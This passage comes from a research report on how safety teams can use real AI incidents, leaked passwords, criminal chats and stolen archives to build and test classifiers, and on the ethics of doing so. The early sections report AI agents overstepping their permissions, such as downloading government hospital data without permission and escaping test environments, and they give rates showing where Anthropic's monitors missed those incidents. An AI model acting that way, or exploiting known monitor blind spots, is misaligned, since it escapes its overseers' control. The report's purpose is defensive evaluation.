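In one incident, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. The AI model that graded its work didn't consistently flag this as a problem, so a team that wants to train on such transcripts will need people to check the labels.

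Users' conversations are another possible source. OpenAI has models search past ChatGPT conversations for those in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. It searches only the conversations of users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models.

### Both companies used the incidents as tests

The two companies' accounts describe testing monitors on the incidents, but not training them. Anthropic ran transcripts from three of its incidents through monitors it hadn't built for this kind of failure. One was the classifier for Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions by the company's coding agent. Another was an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The table gives the share of the agent's actions that each would have flagged.

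| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, but no rate given |

Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have stopped the first two incidents but might not have stopped the third, and that the offline monitor would probably have missed the first. Three real cases were enough to reveal a different weakness in each monitor.

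Other monitors did better, but their results are less informative. Anthropic's cyber classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in every incident. These classifiers block offensive security work in general, and they flag so much that the company doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations. A new monitor for escapes from test environments also caught the incidents reliably. But Anthropic built this monitor in response to the incidents, so they aren't an independent test of it (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

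Anthropic also built new simulations based on the incidents and published the Mythos 5 transcript for other researchers. It added a monitor with instructions aimed at this kind of incident. Through instructions, a language model can use what a team has learned from a real case without training on the transcript.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar work on a model that runs for very long periods. OpenAI turned the model's real failures into evaluations and found that improving results on them also led to safer behaviour in actual use. It then reran the model, with a new monitor in place, in a small set of environments where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The paper gives no rates. The model also ran afresh each time, so it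 didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour.

### Should a team train on rare cases or save them for tests?

The best evidence for training on real cases is that 32 real examples noticeably improved the high-stakes probes. But those examples came from the same datasets as the test examples, so a probe could learn features specific to the setting it was tested in. A team with a handful of incidents has much less to train on. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in evaluations from a single outside partner, and one consisted of four similar runs against the same company. A monitor trained on them could learn to recognise that partner's evaluations rather than misbehaviour, much as a jailbreak classifier can learn to recognise a dataset.

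So few cases are also poor material for estimating a miss rate. Suppose a monitor catches all of *n* independent incidents. The highest miss rate *m* that would still produce such a perfect result 5% of the time is given by

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05.

With four incidents, *m* is 53%, so the monitor could be missing half of all cases. With 19 incidents, *m* is 15%. The monitor would have to catch all of 59 incidents for a team to show that its miss rate was probably below 5%.

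A test can still be useful without giving an accurate percentage. Anthropic learned from the Mythos 5 transcript that its offline monitor had a specific weakness. If the company had first trained the monitor on that transcript, the monitor would probably have flagged it, and the weakness might have gone unnoticed until a similar incident. So a new incident seems more valuable as a test than as a training example, at least at first.

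The team doesn't have to hold an incident back for ever. When one comes to light, the team can run the current monitor on it and record the result. It can then use the incident to write instructions, seed staged variants or train the next version, and test that version on later incidents. Kan and colleagues' rule about file dates in malware tests follows the same principle. The team can also fix a known weakness immediately, since leaving one open just to preserve a test would be hard to defend.

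All the runs and staged variants of one incident have to go in the same set, either training or test, or the monitor will be tested on something very similar to its training data. An incident also stops being a test once the team has adjusted a monitor to catch it. Publishing a transcript can cause a similar problem, because developers may later train language models on it and a company may then use one of those models as a monitor.

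Real harmless transcripts, by contrast, are plentiful. The 9.2 million that Claude reviewed for Anthropic all showed possible signs of internet access, and nearly all turned out not to be serious incidents. They would make realistic hard negatives for training, provided that people check a sample for milder misbehaviour before labelling them harmless. They would also help in setting a threshold. A monitor with a false positive rate of only 0.1% would raise about 9,200 false alarms on them in a search for four incidents.

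## What do stolen passwords and leaked criminal chats add?

Stolen data has probably taught defenders more about passwords than about anything else, because passwords are hard to get honestly. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. So researchers mostly rely on lists that thieves have published. According to *A Survey on Password Guessing* (2022), researchers had tested most password-guessing models either on such lists or on private data they couldn't share.

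A standard choice is the list from RockYou, a gaming website that kept its users' passwords unencrypted. An attacker stole them in 2009, and the copy used in *DALock* (2020) has over 14 million different passwords.

### Old leaks still predict new passwords

A strength meter shows someone choosing a password how easily an attacker could guess it. The popular meter zxcvbn does this partly by checking for leaked passwords and common patterns. A score of 1 means an attacker would need fewer than a million guesses, and a score of 3 means fewer than ten billion.

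Other tools train a model on the leaks. The model learns to predict each character from the ones before it, and the probability of a whole password is the product of these predictions:

P(password) = P(*c*₁) × P(*c*₂ | *c*₁) × … × P(*c*ₙ | *c*₁ … *c*ₙ₋₁).

In a model that predicts passwords one character at a time, "d" is nearly certain after "passwor", so adding it makes the password hardly any stronger. Attackers try probable passwords first, so a password-strength meter can use the same model to mark those passwords as weak.

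In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 9.5 million RockYou passwords. With 100 million guesses, the resulting model correctly guessed 22.5% of the 2.4 million RockYou passwords held back for testing, compared with 19.4% for PassGPT, an earlier model that had not been trained on English. The English training may not explain the whole gain, because the new model was also larger and trained for longer.

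The RockYou list is still useful. Without retraining, the model kept 79% of its success rate on passwords from a 2020 leak that were not in RockYou. Password habits change slowly because people choosing a password aren't trying to fool a model, whereas people who write jailbreaks respond to each new defence. A team that studies passwords can therefore often use an old leak instead of looking for a new one.

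A safety team may not need the whole leak either. *MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on eight leaked password lists. The models could guess passwords from websites and cultures they weren't trained on. More training data improved some models, but others barely changed or got worse. All of them did worse on rare passwords. One reason may be that models trained only on old leaks struggle with passwords that draw on outside knowledge, as *KAPG* (2025) describes.

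### A breach alert needs the stolen passwords themselves

Many people use the same password on several websites, so an attacker with a list of stolen usernames and passwords can try each pair on other sites. This is called credential stuffing. A breach alert warns people that their password is on such a list. Synthetic data can't be used for these alerts, because they depend on whether a particular password really leaked.

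In *A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks*, researchers used data from over 70 breaches to guess the passwords of 32% of the accounts whose university email address appeared in a breach. Some of these passwords appeared exactly in the breach data, and the researchers found others by slightly altering a leaked password. Accounts whose exact password had leaked were nearly four times as likely to show signs that an attacker had used them. Altered passwords still carry some risk, and *Might I Get Pwned* (2021) describes an alert service that checks for those too.

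A service that checks whether a password has been stolen has to do so without obtaining the password. Have I Been Pwned, a free alert service, has the user's device hash the password and send only the first five characters of the hash. Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 16⁵, or about a million, possible prefixes. The service sends back every breached hash that starts with those five characters, and the device checks whether the password's full hash is among them.

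An attacker who learns the prefix can still rule out all but about one in a million passwords, then try the most popular of those that remain. In *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, Li, Pal and colleagues (2019) found that knowing the prefix made guessing 12 times as effective in some contexts, and they designed two safer methods.

Google built another system, which Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*, describe. It checks the username and password together, so it doesn't warn someone merely because a stranger's identical password leaked. In simplified form, it works like this:

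1. The device converts the username and password into a number, *H*, using a deliberately slow hash that makes it expensive to test guesses in bulk.
2. It picks a secret number *a* and sends the server *H*^*a*, along with the first two bytes of the hash.
3. The server raises *H*^*a* to its own secret power *b* and returns the result, *H*^*ab*. It also returns all the breached entries whose hashes start with the same two bytes, each already raised to the power *b*.
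4. The device undoes its own power *a*, which leaves *H*^*b*, and looks for that number among the entries.

The server never receives *H*, and the device can't test guesses against the other entries on its own because it doesn't know *b*. Google's 3.36 billion stolen credentials were divided among 65,536 possible two-byte prefixes, so each request returned about 51,000 entries. The prefix still depended slightly on the password, and Google planned to switch to one that depends only on the username.

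### What happened when Google warned people

Google released the system as a Chrome extension in February 2019. Over four weeks, 667,716 people installed it and it checked 21.2 million logins. About 1.5% of those logins used breached credentials. The rate was 0.2–0.3% on financial and government sites and 3.6–6.3% on video streaming and adult sites.

People changed their password after 26% of the warnings and chose to ignore another 26%. Nearly half of the warnings led to neither during the study. Of the new passwords, 94% were at least as strong as the old ones, and the average zxcvbn strength score rose from 1.6 to 2.9.

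The volunteers who installed the extension may have been more careful than most people. The study also had no comparison group without warnings, so some of the 82,761 password changes might have happened anyway. Even so, it is unusually direct evidence that stolen data can protect people. Google didn't need to train a model on the passwords or let anyone read them.

The same kind of data can do harm when a service handles it differently. In their 2017 review of illicit datasets, Thomas and colleagues at Cambridge contrast Have I Been Pwned with LeakedSource, which sold password hashes, and sometimes the cracked passwords, to anyone. The authorities shut LeakedSource down and arrested its operators.

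### Survey passwords came close to real ones

Some questions about passwords can be studied without leaked credentials, although *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (2023) defends its use of them by arguing that such research is otherwise impossible. *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University* (Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013) studied the passwords of more than 25,000 people at Carnegie Mellon University with the university's permission. The researchers never saw a password. They submitted their code for review, and the university's security staff ran it on an isolated computer and returned only aggregate results. This was possible because an old system stored the passwords in a recoverable form, which few organisations should be doing now.

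The researchers compared these passwords with others that met the university's rules, some from leaks and some from online studies that paid people to create a password. The table shows how many passwords a guessing program found within 360 trillion guesses.

| Passwords | How researchers got them | Guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon accounts | With permission | 44.0% |
| Imitation of the university's sign-up page | Online study | 47.5% |
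| Similar rules, stricter dictionary check | Online study | 42.8% |
| RockYou | Leaked unencrypted | 47.3% |
| Chinese Developer Network | Leaked unencrypted | 42.5% |
| Yahoo Voices | Leaked unencrypted | 37.7% |
| Stratfor | Leaked as hashes, then cracked | 62.0% |
| Gawker | Leaked as hashes, then cracked | 79.1% |

The cracked lists were by far the worst match because they leave out every password that nobody managed to crack. This problem affects a lot of password research. *Generative Deep Learning Techniques for Password Generation* (2020) notes that most leaks contain hashes, so researchers can train only on passwords that existing methods could recover. A model trained on those passwords learns least about the ones that are hardest to guess.

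RockYou is probably a worse stand-in for the university's passwords than the online studies are, although the table alone makes them look about equally good. RockYou's passwords averaged 12.6 characters, while those from the university and both studies averaged 10.7. Only 42,496 of RockYou's 32.6 million passwords met the university's rules, and people who choose a complicated password when nobody makes them are probably unusual.

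Mazurek and colleagues also ran the kind of swap that was missing from SusFactor's experiment on jailbreaks. They trained one guessing program with 3,000 real university passwords and another with 3,000 from the study that imitated the sign-up page. The two programs guessed the remaining university passwords about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. But both had also trained on public data that included RockYou and other leaks. The study passwords replaced a sample from the target population, but the experiment didn't show that a team could do without leaks altogether.

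Passwords written by a language model have weaker support. Palaniappan and He (2026), in *Multilingual AI-Driven Password Strength Estimation with Similarity-Based Detection*, had ChatGPT write 19,998 passwords and found that they matched 99.92% of a set of leaked LinkedIn passwords. They conclude that leaked databases are no longer necessary. But they counted two passwords as a match if their Jaro similarity was above 0.5. If the passwords have lengths *x* and *y* and share *m* characters in roughly the same places, and *t* is half the number of shared characters that are out of order, the similarity is

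(*m*/*x* + *m*/*y* + (*m* − *t*)/*m*) / 3.

By this measure, "monkey12" matches "summer12". They share four characters in the same order, so the similarity is (4/8 + 4/8 + 4/4)/3, or 0.67. But guessing one wouldn't get anyone into an account that uses the other. PassGPT+ had to match passwords exactly, and its first 10,000 guesses found just 0.0093% of its test passwords, even though it was trained on millions of leaked ones. The 99.92% therefore reflects the loose threshold much more than ChatGPT's ability to guess passwords. Palaniappan and He also needed leaked passwords to run their test.

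A company can instead publish statistics about its users' passwords. Yahoo authorised the release of password frequency data, with random noise added to protect individuals. *DALock* used this data in some experiments, but couldn't use it with strength models because it contains no actual passwords.

### Leaked chats explain how criminal groups work

Chats have leaked from several ransomware groups, including Conti, Black Basta and LockBit, which lock victims' files and demand money to release them. In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked more than 168,000 of Conti's internal messages in response to Russia's invasion. *Money Over Morals* (2023) used the messages and the group's cryptocurrency addresses to study its payments, its teams and who did what. The leak gave outsiders information about Conti's staff, which they could learn little about from its malware and ransom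 notes alone. The researchers meant their findings mainly for law enforcement and policymakers.

*Inside LockBit* (2025) used a language model on a smaller leak containing 208 negotiation chats. A program grouped the attackers' messages by similarity, and the model then interpreted each group and labelled its behaviour. This can help an analyst find recurring tactics, but 208 chats is a small sample, and in many of them the victim never wrote anything. The database also shows repeated visits to some chats over long periods. The researchers suspect these came from other researchers checking for news, so the visits may not reflect how victims behaved.

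No published study appears to show that training on chats like these improves a detector. They also may not help a classifier for cyberattack requests very much. Conti's members were writing to each other, and the leak came nine months before the release of ChatGPT, so the archive has no examples of criminals asking a chatbot for help. That difference in form could matter as much here as it did for detectors of prompt injection. A team could still use the published research on Conti to list the tasks such a group needs done, then generate synthetic requests for them, without holding the archive.

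Leaked records have been more clearly useful for testing. Researchers use honeypots to record the attacks that booters carry out for paying customers. To find out how many attacks the honeypots missed, one group compared the honeypot records with attack logs from the booters' databases, some leaked and some scraped from their websites. According to Thomas and colleagues, the group argued that there was no other reliable record of which attacks the booters had launched. The researchers learned from these logs about attacks their honeypots had missed. A company's logs of flagged jailbreaks can't be used this way because they leave out the jailbreaks it failed to detect.

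### Invented secrets and planted decoys

Companies also use detectors to find secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that staff have left in code by mistake. Similar detectors look for personal data, such as card numbers and addresses. Many of these items have a fixed format, so a program can generate as many fake ones as a team needs. For example, the last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so a fake number can pass the check as easily as a stolen one.

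The text around a card number has no fixed format, so it is harder to imitate than the number itself. A detector trained on card numbers in neat forms may therefore miss one in an email. Passwords have no fixed format either, but Mazurek and colleagues' work suggests that passwords from a well-designed study can be nearly as good as real ones.

Invented secrets have an advantage in testing because the team knows exactly how many there are. If it plants 200 in its own files and the detector finds 188, the miss rate for secrets like those is 6%. With real files, nobody knows how many secrets the detector has missed.

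A company can also plant a fake username and password, or a fake access key, where an intruder is likely to look. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use these decoys, so an attempt to log in with one is strong evidence of a break-in. This method needs no training data, real or synthetic.

### Stolen data can be bad data

*Internet Census 2012* describes how one person scanned the whole internet using Carna, a botnet of devices that accepted empty or default passwords. CAIDA, a group that measures the internet, found that proxies in front of some of these devices had spoiled the results for port 80, the usual port for websites. Krenc, Hohlfeld and Feldmann (2014) found numerous other technical problems in *An Internet census taken by an illegal botnet*. Researchers can't lawfully repeat the scan from the same hijacked devices to sort out the errors. The data might still help someone who needs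 a comparison with the internet of 2012, but Thomas and colleagues think that in many cases there is no good argument for using it.

Leaked exploit kits pose a different problem, because getting hold of an artifact doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from it. An exploit kit is software that a criminal runs on a web server to attack visitors' browsers. Defenders can usually capture the code that it sends to a browser, but the code that stays on the server is harder to get. The Blackhole kit was an exception, since a version of it leaked in May 2011, but Virus Bulletin (2012) reported that there was still no comprehensive analysis of it long afterwards.

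*PExy* (De Maio, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2014) automatically analysed the server-side source code of several exploit kits to find out what checks it makes. Defenders can use the results to make a decoy browser look more like a victim that the kit would attack.

But the leaked code can differ from what victims receive. Kits normally obfuscate their code, scrambling it so that people and security products struggle to recognise it. Thomas and colleagues describe researchers who studied 30 kits and warned that their results were biased, partly because the leaked source code lacked this obfuscation. *Kizzle*, by Stock, Livshits and Zorn, reports that the code kits deliver varies greatly, while the code underneath varies much less. A detector trained only on the leaked source could therefore miss the scrambled version unless it unpacked the code first. Defenders can also try to recreate the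 missing obfuscation. *Next Generation Of Exploit Kit Detection* describes rebuilding kits' obfuscators from captured samples.

Allodi, Kotov and Massacci collected 34 leaked kits for *MalwareLab* and found that some had missing functions or wouldn't run properly. They tested 10 of the working ones against different versions of Windows, browsers and plug-ins. Some kits avoid attacking the same machine twice, so the team had to clear the kits' records when it resumed an interrupted test. Otherwise, a kit that skipped a machine it had already attacked would have looked like one that had failed.

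## When is it ethical to use stolen data?

A safety team usually can't ask the people described in stolen data for permission to use it. University researchers have faced this problem for years, so most of the guidance comes from research ethics, and some of it doesn't suit companies well.

### The Menlo principles

The usual guide in computer security is *The Menlo Report* (2012), which Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues wrote with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They took three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to the ethics of medical and behavioural research, and added a fourth.

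Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. Consent for one purpose doesn't cover another, so people who wrote to a company for help haven't agreed to a study of their messages. Researchers who can't get consent may ask an ethics board, which reviews studies before they start, to waive it. Under US rules, the board must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk, that the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare, and that the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must also tell people about the study afterwards, and boards often require them to destroy a person's data on request.

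Beneficence means reducing harms and increasing benefits. A team that can't ask people to accept a risk has to reduce it, for example by removing identifying details it doesn't need and destroying the risky records when the work is over. It may weigh the remaining risk to individuals against the benefit to society, but not against the benefit to itself.

Justice concerns who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. Researchers shouldn't choose people merely because they are convenient to study. This rule is hard to follow with stolen data, because researchers use whatever has leaked.

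The added principle, respect for law and public interest, means finding out which laws apply, being open about methods and taking responsibility for the results. An ethics board's waiver doesn't remove a legal duty to get permission.

Dittrich and colleagues think that whether any of this applies to researchers should depend on whether their work could harm anyone. They disagree with researchers who believe they are exempt because they study a file and not people. Dittrich and colleagues' examples of private information include data that criminals captured by recording people's online financial transactions.

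### What researchers did in practice

In 2017, Thomas and colleagues reviewed how 28 papers that used illicit data had dealt with these questions. Only 12 had a section on ethics. Two reported approval from an ethics board, two reported an exemption, and 24 didn't mention a board. Some of the 24 may have had approval without saying so. But the reviewers had deliberately looked for papers that discussed ethics, so the typical paper probably handled ethics worse.

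Even the two approvals don't show that a board considered the stolen data, because both studies needed approval for their surveys or similar research with people. One of the exemptions was based on the claim that the data contained no personal information, although it came from booter databases and probably included email addresses.

The most common safeguard, and the easiest, was a promise not to identify anyone, which appeared in ten papers. Four discussed sharing the data only under controls, and two described storing it securely. Some researchers who studied criminal forums had republished the leaked databases, with private information still in them, so that others could check their work. This let anyone download the databases, including other criminals.

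Thomas and colleagues found five common justifications for using stolen data: that others had already used it, that it was public, that the research did no additional harm, that criminals were using it anyway, and that the research was impossible without it. The first is the weakest, because the earlier papers may have been unethical too, or may have used the data quite differently.

### Should the default be no?

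Ienca and Vayena (2021), in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?*, accept that such research can be lawful when the researchers had no part in the hack and the data is already public. They don't think that makes it ethical. Their position, according to EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?*, is that research with hacked data is unethical by default because it violates people's privacy and lacks their consent. They allow exceptions under six conditions, which The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* summarises:

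1. The researchers couldn't have collected the data by conventional means.
2. The research has high social value, and its benefits clearly outweigh the possible harms.
3. Identifiable people give explicit, informed consent. If that is impossible, the risk must be minimal and the benefits obvious.
4. The researchers record how and where they obtained the data.
5. They say openly when they have used identifiable data without consent, and how they protected people's privacy and security.
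6. An ethics board or similar body reviews the research.

These conditions are sensible, but words such as "obvious" leave a lot of room for interpretation. A safety team will nearly always think the benefits of its own work are obvious, so it matters a lot that someone outside the team applies the conditions.

*Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data* (Boustead and Herr, 2020) first asks researchers to find out how the data became public, including who collected it, who leaked it and why, and whether anyone had a reason to alter it or release only part of it. The answers matter for ethics as well as data quality, because a study of misleading data exposes people to risk without producing knowledge. They can be hard to get. For example, Russian intelligence agencies passed stolen documents through WikiLeaks to hide their involvement. A team training a classifier has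 another reason to ask, because a leaker who expects defenders to train on an archive could plant misleading examples in it.

Boustead and Herr also raise a fairness problem. People who can't avoid a badly secured service are more likely to have their data stolen, so they would bear more of the risk from research on leaks. They say some uses should raise serious concerns, such as training an algorithm on leaked messages to identify LGBTQ people from their writing.

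The two approaches will often lead to the same decision. Boustead and Herr do not presume against using leaks, but they want ethics boards to lean towards a full review, and they expect either consent or evidence that the additional risk is minimal. Their questions matter most for a unique, securely stored archive that someone edited before release. A team could meet most of Ienca and Vayena's conditions with such an archive and still learn nothing reliable from it.

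Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Conundrums*, applied the six conditions to a real project and concluded that they could go ahead. They wanted to study how online behaviour differs between far-right extremists who turn to violence and those who don't. Their two hacked datasets were the database of Iron March, a neo-fascist forum with over 1,500 accounts, and more than 40 million posts from Gab, a social network with little moderation. The data included private communications that the researchers couldn't get elsewhere, and Gab blocks automated collection of its posts.

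The researchers argued that asking for consent could do more harm than going without it. They would have had to identify people who used false names, some of whom might have since left the movement. Contacting them could cause shame or fear, draw them back in, or make the researchers targets. Victoria University's ethics board in Melbourne approved the project and waived consent. The researchers agreed to replace usernames with codes, avoid direct quotations and limit how long anyone spent reading the material. They accept that someone could still re-identify users, partly because the original data remains online.

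The researchers point out that extremists would be unlikely to consent to research that opposes their aims, but an expected refusal is normally a reason not to study people. The case for going ahead therefore has to rest on the public interest in preventing violence, and the researchers say openly that they are taking the side of liberal democracy. A safety team could make a similar argument for studying a ransomware gang's chats, but not for studying the gang's victims, whose names and files may be in the same archive.

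### Attackers already have it, and the harm is done

The best argument for breach alerts like Google's is that attackers already have the passwords. Thomas and colleagues think using stolen data this way may be ethical if it prevents or reduces harm without causing greater harm.

The argument is much weaker when the defence has nothing to do with how criminals use the archive. If a hospital's records leak, for example, an AI company that trains a general classifier on them does nothing to stop criminals from blackmailing the patients. The company's cleaned and labelled copy may also be more dangerous than the one the criminals have, because it is easier to search. Boustead and Herr want ethics boards to consider whether this work could put people at further risk.

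Stolen data can keep causing harm after it becomes public, although people also say that the harm is over by then. In 2015, hackers published user data from Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs. Much of the harm came afterwards, when other people searched the data and exposed the users. Waldek and colleagues describe broken relationships, suicides, and imprisonment in countries that ban homosexuality.

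Researchers have also used the Ashley Madison data, and Research Whisperer's *Ethics in an age of data breaches* (2018) quotes several of their justifications. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana relied on lawyers who considered the data permissible to use because it was in the public domain and the press could use it too. Another team worked with anonymised data and published only aggregate results, and its universities' ethics boards exempted the study.

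The second approach is far better, because aggregate results are unlikely to expose anyone. It is still open to the objection that people have a right to decide whether to take part. Bioethics Today's *Ashley Madison & Using Stolen Data* argues that researchers must get consent from identifiable people and an independent review, however valuable the results. It would allow non-identified data at most, and only after a review. Someone who cares only about consequences can reject this view, but must then show that the research does no harm. The researchers need to keep the data secure and avoid identifying anyone. Those precautions aren't enough for some material, such as images of child abuse, because every viewing counts as further abuse of the child.

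### Does using stolen data reward theft?

Using a stolen archive might encourage more thefts, or suggest that researchers approve of the original one. The best reply is that most thieves don't care what researchers do. A ransomware gang publishes files to frighten its next victim into paying, and would do so even if no researcher opened them.

That reply doesn't work when the thief wants researchers to use the data. The person behind the Carna botnet published its scan for others to use, so each paper that relied on the scan helped make the botnet a success. The reply also doesn't work when the team pays for the data, even if the purchase is legal. A company could end up paying indirectly, for instance by subscribing to a service that buys leaks from criminals.

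Most objections about complicity therefore depend on the team's conduct. A team that downloads one old archive, pays nobody and condemns the theft probably has little effect on future thefts. An AI company that trains on every new leak is more likely to encourage them, because thieves can anticipate its regular demand.

### Would the victims want it used?

People whose data was stolen would probably be glad to see it used against criminals in breach alerts, which help the same people whose passwords leaked. A team has less reason to assume they would welcome its use in a classifier that mostly protects somebody else's customers. Victims' wishes also vary, and someone whose medical complaint is in an archive may want nobody to read it again for any purpose.

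A team that takes this argument seriously may acquire duties as well as permission. Malécot and Inoue studied the Carna scan using records from their own network, which the botnet had probed. They then realised that the records contained the addresses of hijacked devices that anyone could break into by guessing the password. The devices' owners would presumably have wanted a warning more than published research. Malécot and Inoue kept the addresses secret while they looked for an ethical and practical way to deal with them, and Thomas and colleagues couldn't find out whether they succeeded. Criminals exploited the same weakness to build the Mirai botnet in 2016.

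To estimate whether victims would want their stolen data used, a company could describe the proposed use to a sample of its own customers and ask whether they would object if the data were theirs. Their answers wouldn't amount to consent from the victims, but they would be better evidence than the team's own opinion. If many customers objected, the team could no longer claim that victims would want the data used.

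### When a substitute exists

The best-known refusal to use stolen data concerns Patreon, a website where supporters give artists and other creators long-term funding. *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* (Poor and Davidson, 2016) describes the researchers' plan to study Patreon projects by scraping, or using a program to save web pages automatically. They couldn't find a way to reach every project, and Patreon didn't answer their email. Then, in October 2015, hackers published the entire site, about 15 gigabytes of data, including the project records the researchers wanted, passwords and what appeared to be private messages.

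The two researchers disagreed at first. One thought the data was now public, like a newspaper archive. They asked a mailing list of internet researchers, where nobody was willing to use the data without reservations. They found three arguments for using it and six against, and decided not to use it. Among the arguments against were that they might see private messages while cleaning the data and that they might appear to legitimise the crime. The last was that they wanted the data but didn't need it.

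Scraping was a weaker substitute for the leak because it would have given Poor and Davidson an incomplete sample, and they couldn't have been certain of conclusions based on it. They accepted this limitation, and thought they could collect all or most of the same data in more acceptable ways. Scraping also has ethical problems, since it often breaks a website's terms of service.

A safety team can reply that it has more at stake. A slightly less accurate study of crowdfunding hurts nobody, but a fraud detector trained on poor data may miss frauds that cost people their savings. This is a serious argument, so it matters how much less accurate the detector would be without the stolen data. The team can estimate this without opening the stolen archive. It can train one version of its detector on synthetic data and another on a small set of real examples obtained with permission, then compare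 them on further real examples. Mazurek and colleagues made a similar comparison with passwords and found little difference. If the gap is small, the team can hardly call the stolen data necessary. If it is large, the team should first try to get more real data with permission.

Thomas and colleagues accept necessity as a justification for using stolen data only when the work has enough public benefit and does no additional harm. Necessity therefore doesn't justify a project of little value, even if the data is irreplaceable.

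### What changes when a company is training a product

University researchers usually have an ethics board to consult, even if many haven't done so, but a company may have none. Boustead and Herr explain that the US rules on research with people apply only at federally funded institutions. Dittrich and colleagues wrote their principles for corporate researchers too, but proposed no way to enforce them. A company can set up its own board or ask an outside one to review the work. The reviewers need to understand the technology, and they shouldn't report to the people who want to launch the product.

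Commercial gain doesn't make a use unethical. A company that sells a fraud detector can protect far more people than an academic paper does. But the company can't count its profit as a benefit when it weighs the risks to people in the archive, because those people don't share in the profit. Much of the public value of research comes from publishing the results so that everyone can use and check them. If a company keeps its classifier and methods secret, the benefit goes mainly to its customers, and outsiders can't tell whether it handled the data properly. The company could partly fix this by publishing where the data came from, what it did with the data and how much the data helped.

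The hardest difference to address is how long the data's influence lasts. *The Menlo Report* says researchers should destroy risky records after a reasonable period or keep protecting them. A company can delete an archive after training a classifier on it, but the archive has already shaped the classifier's parameters. If someone in the archive later asks the company to remove their data, the company may have to retrain the classifier without that data. A classifier that outputs only a score is less likely to reveal a person's messages than a model that writes text, but the company may later reuse the training set for another purpose, which an ethics review of the original project wouldn't cover.

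It therefore makes sense to judge each use of an archive separately. A team that only tests on an archive can delete it afterwards. Training needs a stronger justification, because the company keeps using what it took from the archive as long as the model is in service. Using an archive to seed synthetic examples falls somewhere in between, and how much justification it needs depends on whether the examples contain details of real people or only general techniques.

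### What security conferences require

Conferences have some power over researchers who want to publish. USENIX, an association that runs a leading security conference, required every paper submitted for 2026 to include an appendix on ethics. Researchers had to identify everyone their work might affect, including the research team, and describe the possible harms, including those they hadn't managed to reduce. They also had to explain why they decided both to do the research and to publish it. The organisers could reject a paper without a full review if this appendix was missing or inadequate.

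The guidelines rule out several of the excuses in Thomas and colleagues' review. Authors can't justify a method by showing that earlier papers used it. Approval from an ethics board isn't enough either, because board members may not understand security research. Authors without access to a board have to say so if their work would need approval elsewhere. Studying data that users expect to be private can violate their rights even if it causes no tangible harm. USENIX tells authors that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research.

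For 2027, USENIX recommends but does not require an ethics appendix. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, interviewed people about ethics at security conferences and heard complaints that the policies were complex and changed from year to year. Several interviewees also warned that too many rules could encourage mere compliance, such as having a language model write the ethics section. That is a real danger, but a voluntary section is also easy to leave out. None of these rules apply to a company that trains a classifier and never submits a paper about it.

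### A leaked archive of support tickets

Suppose an online shop wants a classifier that recognises fraudsters who contact customer support pretending to own someone else's account. Criminals have hacked a rival retailer and published 400,000 of its support tickets. Some contain real attempts at this fraud, and the shop would like to train on them.

The archive fails Ienca and Vayena's first condition, because the shop can get similar data elsewhere. Its own support tickets probably resemble its future traffic more closely than a rival's do. It could also pay testers to impersonate customers who have agreed to take part. If it has too few real fraud cases, it could ask other retailers to describe the techniques they see, and generate synthetic examples from their descriptions.

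The balance of risks and benefits is also poor. If one ticket in 200 is fraudulent, the archive contains 2,000 frauds and 398,000 messages from honest customers. Nobody has labelled them, so the shop's staff or a model would have to read the honest messages to find the frauds. Tickets like these can contain addresses, order histories and answers to security questions, which are what an impersonator needs. The rival's customers would bear the risk of a second leak, while the shop's customers would get most of the benefit.

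The shop would have to contact strangers at their stolen email addresses to ask for consent, and some would learn of the theft that way. An ethics board shouldn't waive consent, because the shop could do the project without the archive. The shop could record where it downloaded the files, but it couldn't easily tell whether the criminals had removed or altered any tickets. Protecting privacy would also make the data less useful. For example, a fraudster may reveal themselves by giving the wrong date of birth, and the classifier can't learn from that if the shop blanks out every date. The shop also has no ethics board, so it would need to find independent reviewers and let them reject the project.

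The shop should therefore not train on the archive. If it mainly wants to know how well its classifier works on another company's tickets, it could ask the rival for help, since the rival still has the originals and a relationship with the customers who wrote them. The rival could run the classifier on its own computers and send back only the error rates, much as Carnegie Mellon's security staff did for Mazurek and colleagues. The rival would still have to comply with data-protection law.

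The answer might be different if the tickets came from the support desk of a criminal service that sells hijacked accounts. Most of the people writing in would be fraudsters explaining what had worked and what hadn't, and no lawful business would have equivalent records. The shop would still need an independent review and would have to remove any victims' details. With those safeguards, it could reasonably study the fraudsters' methods, test its classifier on their messages and then delete the archive.

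## What does data-protection law allow?

The European Union's main data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not it is secret. If a thief publishes a customer's address, a company still needs a legal basis to download it.

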